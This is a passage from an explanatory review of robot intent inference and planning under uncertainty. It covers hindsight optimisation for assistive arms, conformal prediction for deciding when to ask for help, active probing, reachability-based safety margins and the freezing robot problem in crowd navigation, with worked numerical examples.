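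Solving the POMDP exactly would require considering everything the robot might learn later and how it would respond. That takes too long, so Javdani and colleagues use an approximation called *hindsight optimisation*. It assumes that the robot will know the goal from the next step onwards, which lets the computer solve each goal separately and average the results. Their system updates its help 50 times a second.

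Because of this assumption, the robot never acts just to find out the goal. Suppose a robot has to fetch a woman either a mug or a glass, and she is equally likely to want each. The penalty is 10 for fetching the wrong one, 1 for asking her, and 0.5 for each step spent waiting. Fetching either one now has an expected penalty of 5. If she is sitting still and giving no clues, asking is the sensible choice. But under the approximation, the robot plans as if she will reveal her goal by the next step anyway, so the penalty for waiting appears to be only 0.5. The robot waits, repeats the calculation at the next step, and waits again.

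Javdani and colleagues accept that their method doesn't value actions for the information they would provide, because a user with a joystick constantly provides evidence and frequent questions would probably frustrate her. *High-Level Human Intention Learning for Cooperative Decision-Making* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of average over possible goals to choose a rescue robot's next job when the robot doesn't know which job a human teammate is doing. The paper calls this rule "active learning", but the rule doesn't value actions for the information they would provide either.

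The robot must also avoid treating its own movements as evidence of the user's goal. If it moves the arm towards the kettle and then infers the goal from the arm's path, it assigns the kettle a higher probability without any new evidence from the user. Javdani and colleagues therefore update the probabilities using only the user's commands.

### What users thought of the help

In the 2015 study, ten people with experience in robotics used the arm to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster and moved the joysticks less with hindsight optimisation than with *blending*, which helps towards one predicted goal, as Jain and Argall's arm does. They still leaned towards blending, averaging 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimisation), but the preference was not statistically significant. One user disliked feeling that the arm had "a mind of its own". People who preferred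 hindsight optimisation tended to let the robot do most of the work and corrected it when necessary, while those who preferred blending often steered against it.

A harder task gave a different result. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) analysed results from 22 able-bodied people who used a robot arm to spear one of three bites of food on a plate. The joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, so users had to keep switching modes. With hindsight optimisation, the task took 18.5 seconds on average. With blending, the robot gave no help for 69% of the time, and users waited an average of 29.4 seconds before it gave any. By then they had already done the hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards. That movement is the same for every bite, so a robot can help with it without knowing which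 bite the user wants.

This time users ranked hindsight optimisation above blending, but not significantly above steering the arm without help. A fully autonomous robot was fastest but chose the bite itself, and one user complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". When the food's estimated location was slightly off, hindsight optimisation kept moving the fork back to the wrong spot as users tried to adjust it.

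The comparison may slightly understate how well blending can work. The version tested based its confidence on the distance to the nearest object, so it couldn't help from far away even when the user's commands clearly indicated one goal. However, three bites on the same plate would be hard to tell apart early on with any method.

In a third study, people tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped them, and the two could not work on the same box at once. With one method, the robot waited until it was 50% confident about the person's next box, then committed to a different one. The other method was hindsight optimisation. The robot's hand came within 8 centimetres of the person's, which counted as a collision, in 8 of 26 trials with the first method and in none with hindsight optimisation. But the job took 65.9 seconds on average with hindsight optimisation and 60.6 with the first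 method, partly because the first method could use a faster motion planner. Slower movements may also have made collisions easier to avoid. People gave lower ratings after a collision, but ratings did not differ detectably between the two methods.

### When a question is worth asking

A robot that can ask questions has to decide which ones are worth interrupting the person to ask. In *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy*, Javdani (2017) argues that a robot needs only enough information to choose its next action. Entropy, by contrast, measures all uncertainty, whether or not it affects that choice.

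In the kitchen example, the arm should wait after the woman's two steps east, at a cost of 5, because there is a 27% chance that she wants the towel. If she told the arm her goal, it would have to wait only when she wanted the towel, which would reduce the expected cost to about 1.4. A truthful answer is therefore worth up to 3.6 units. If she doesn't want the towel, learning whether she wants the kettle or the door is worth nothing, because the arm can go ahead in either case. A rule based on entropy, like the one BALI uses, can't distinguish between these two kinds of information.

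*PACT* (2026) limits the number of questions a household robot can ask each day. In the simplest versions, a language model is given the person's profile and recent intents, the robot's guesses and the number of questions already used, and is instructed to ask when the guesses conflict or none is reliable. The system in Levine's *Risk-bounded coordination of human-robot teams through concurrent intent recognition and adaptation* (2019) instead estimates the risk that the joint plan will fail. It chooses actions that are safe enough and asks questions when the answers would usefully reduce its uncertainty.

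*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, a system for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, where the uncertainty is about what the person meant. KnowNo uses *conformal prediction*, which turns a model's scores into a list of options that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. The robot acts if the list has one option and asks for help if it has several.

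Suppose the robot must be right 90% of the time, and its designer has 19 example situations with known answers. The method works as follows:

1. For each example, the designer subtracts the language model's score for the right answer from 1. A high result means that the model did badly.
2. The designer sorts the results and takes the 18th smallest, because 90% of 19 + 1 is 18. Say it is 0.8.
3. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a score of at least 0.2.

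If the woman says "heat some water" and the language model gives the kettle 0.55 and the pan 0.35, the robot asks which she wants. If the scores are 0.85 and 0.10, it uses the kettle. The guarantee holds because a new situation of the same kind as the examples is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being in the first 18. The model's scores needn't be accurate probabilities. Poor scores only make the lists longer, so the robot asks more often.

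In simulations and on real robots, KnowNo consistently reached the chosen rate of task completion, with 10% to 24% less human help than methods without a guarantee. The guarantee assumes that the text given to the language model fully describes the objects, that the robot can carry out the proposed actions, that people answer its questions faithfully, and that new situations resemble the examples. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the last assumption is less plausible over a sequence of decisions, where one action affects the next situation.

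*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies the same technique to a vision-language model that checks which of a robot's possible behaviours suit the task. Several may be suitable, so the calibration penalises leaving any of them out. The robot therefore asks about all the plausible choices instead of guessing a preference the user hasn't stated.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the 90% guarantee is an average over situations. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, warn that the connection between such guarantees and a decision maker's goals is unclear. For example, if the woman wants the towel on one morning in ten, a list that always leaves it out is still right 90% of the time, but an arm that relies on that list could hit her every time she wants the towel.

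### Actions that make people reveal themselves

A robot can also learn by acting and watching how the person responds. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a self-driving car acts in ways that reveal a human driver's preferences. In simulation, this improved both the driver's experience and overall performance compared with learning by observation alone. The model assumes that the driver doesn't change her way of driving in response to the car.

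*Toward Safe and Efficient Human–Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling* (Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and Bobick, 2023) describes a self-driving car that uses a warning signal to learn whether a pedestrian is paying attention to it. The paper models an aware pedestrian as weighing reaching her goal against keeping away from the car, and an unaware one as considering only her goal. In both cases, the softmax rule gives the probability of each action, allowing for some random behaviour. The car turns on the signal when the risk of a collision starts to limit its plan.

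Suppose the car puts the probability that the pedestrian is aware at 0.5. If she is far away, she would probably keep walking in either case, so the car learns little by watching her. After a signal, an aware pedestrian might stop with probability 0.8 and an unaware one with probability 0.1. If she stops, the probability that she is aware rises to 0.89. If she keeps walking, it falls to 0.18, and the car can plan around her more cautiously.

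The signal can also make an unaware pedestrian aware, so it changes what the car is trying to measure. That is good for safety, but her response then doesn't show whether she had noticed the car before the signal. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, where the designer decides how pedestrians respond.

### Planning for every plausible movement

If a robot can neither ask nor wait for more evidence, it can plan for everything the person might do. In the most cautious version, the robot ignores her goal and plans for every place she could physically reach. If she can take one step in any of four directions or stand still, she could be on any of 5 tiles after one step, 25 after three and 61 after five, so the tiles she could reach soon cover a whole kitchen. In one of Bajcsy's examples, a robot that plans this way has to leave the room.

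*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) develops a compromise that Bajcsy also uses, in which the robot rules out only very unlikely actions. After the woman's two steps east, the observer that lists all three goals gives another step east a probability of 0.63, south 0.19, and north and west 0.09 each. Ruling out actions with a probability below 0.1 leaves east and south. If these remain the only options for three steps, she could end up on any of 4 tiles, compared with 16 if she could step in any direction.

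This protects her on paths that would be negligible in an averaged forecast. Four steps south in a row may be improbable, but the robot still plans for them as long as each one passes the threshold. The threshold has to be low, though, because the probabilities still come from the model. If the towel isn't on the list, a step south has a probability of just under 0.1, so the robot discards the step she is about to take. A threshold of 0.05 would keep that step, but it would also keep the other three directions and make the prediction as broad as the worst case. Inferring β, as Fisac and colleagues do, can help when the model fits badly.

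Conformal prediction can set the size of the protected area from data instead. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) predicts a region for each of a person's joints at each future moment. Its guarantee assumes the recordings are independent and come from the same distribution as the movements the robot will encounter. A designer also has to check whether such a guarantee covers the whole body or each joint separately. If each of 20 joints has a 99% chance of staying in its region, the chance that at least one leaves could be as high as 20%.

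### The freezing robot problem

Caution can also stop a robot from moving. Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the *freezing robot problem* in *Unfreezing the robot*. When a crowd is complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres, even though a usable path usually exists.

Better predictions of each person's movement don't necessarily help. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) explains that the problem remains even if the robot knows exactly where everyone would walk. If several people approach shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap, so the robot has to go around the whole group. In one test, a robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way, although they would probably have moved aside.

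Trautman and Krause's solution is to predict the robot and the people together. Their model multiplies the probabilities of everyone's individual paths by a factor for each pair at each moment:

1 − α × exp(−d / 2h²)

d is the distance between the two, h sets the size of the safety margin and α sets how strongly the model discourages closeness. The factor is small when they are close and approaches 1 as they move apart. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths and follows its own part of it.

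Suppose two people are approaching side by side, and each is 0.6 times as likely to move aside as to walk straight on. With α = 1 and 2h² = 1 metre, passing 0.2 metres from both gives a combined factor of 0.03, while passing 0.8 metres from both gives 0.30. For a single moment, both people moving aside scores 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.30, or 0.11, compared with 0.03 if neither does, so it is more than three times as probable. The robot can therefore head between them before they have made room.

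*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) tested this idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot had to travel six metres through the crowd, and the team collected 488 runs over about three months. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative planner, which also inferred where people were going. At densities near one person per square metre, the cooperative planner performed about as well as a human steering the robot. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

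This is good evidence that people make room, at least for a robot they notice. Diners hardly noticed the robot's first version in dense crowds, so the researchers made it bulkier and gave it a sun hat and a tablet for a face. An operator also stayed within a few metres for safety, which probably affected the crowd, although the researchers tried to keep conditions the same for every planner.

A robot can also expect too much cooperation from people. The hospital planner in *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) assumes that both sides want to cooperate, and in some runs it left the person to make room, which a patient with a walking frame might not be able to do. *Frozone* (2020) avoids this assumption by identifying pedestrians who could trap the robot and steering away from the area where that might happen. It is designed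 for crowds of up to one person per square metre.

Freezing also occurs in milder forms. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that a car creeping across a junction and a robot joining a stream of pedestrians too fast have the same underlying problem as freezing. Stopping is not always the safe choice, either. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes a robot that stopped in the middle of pedestrians' path when it would probably have been out of their way if it had kept going. The pedestrians couldn't tell whether to wait, and eventually walked around it on both sides. Some planners discussed in *Look Further* (2026) move the robot aside early to make room for people.

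### When people respond to the robot

If a person makes room for a robot, her movements depend partly on what the robot does. McGhan's assumption that the robot has no influence on the person's intent then no longer holds, and the robot can mistake the effects of its own behaviour for evidence about her goal.

Suppose the woman is back at her starting point, with the kettle three tiles east and the door three tiles north, and the robot has parked its arm on the tile directly north of her. She steps east. If the observer ignores the arm, the probability that she wants the kettle rises to 0.88, as before. An observer that includes the arm in its model gives only 0.63, because the arm means that someone who wants the door would also have to start by stepping east or west. If she does want the door, and the robot uses the 0.88 to decide that its arm isn't in her way, it will leave the arm there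 and keep forcing the detour that misled it.

Users of shared autonomy adapt too. In the grasping study, participants who let the arm do most of the work gave it fewer commands from which to infer their goal. Hindsight optimisation assumes that users ignore the help when choosing their commands, but Javdani later extended it to learn how assistance changes people's behaviour and to use what it learns when choosing how to help.

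People's reactions to a robot can also invalidate a statistical guarantee. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) explains that safety margins calibrated on people walking without a robot lose their guarantee once people start reacting to one. Each new robot plan can change how they move. The proposed method simulates people's responses to a plan, recalculates the margins and revises the plan. This removes the assumption that people ignore the robot, but the margins are only as reliable as the simulated responses.

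Bajcsy's method for driving checks whether people respond as expected. In a simulated roundabout, a robot car that guards against everything another driver could do makes unnecessary manoeuvres and gives up on merging. Bajcsy's method instead infers how the robot car influences the other driver and, if that driver tends to cooperate, treats fewer situations as unsafe. A version that did this without checking how well the model fitted the driver's behaviour ended in a collision. The full method returns to worst-case caution when the driver stops behaving as the model predicts, so an uncooperative driver can still prevent the merge.
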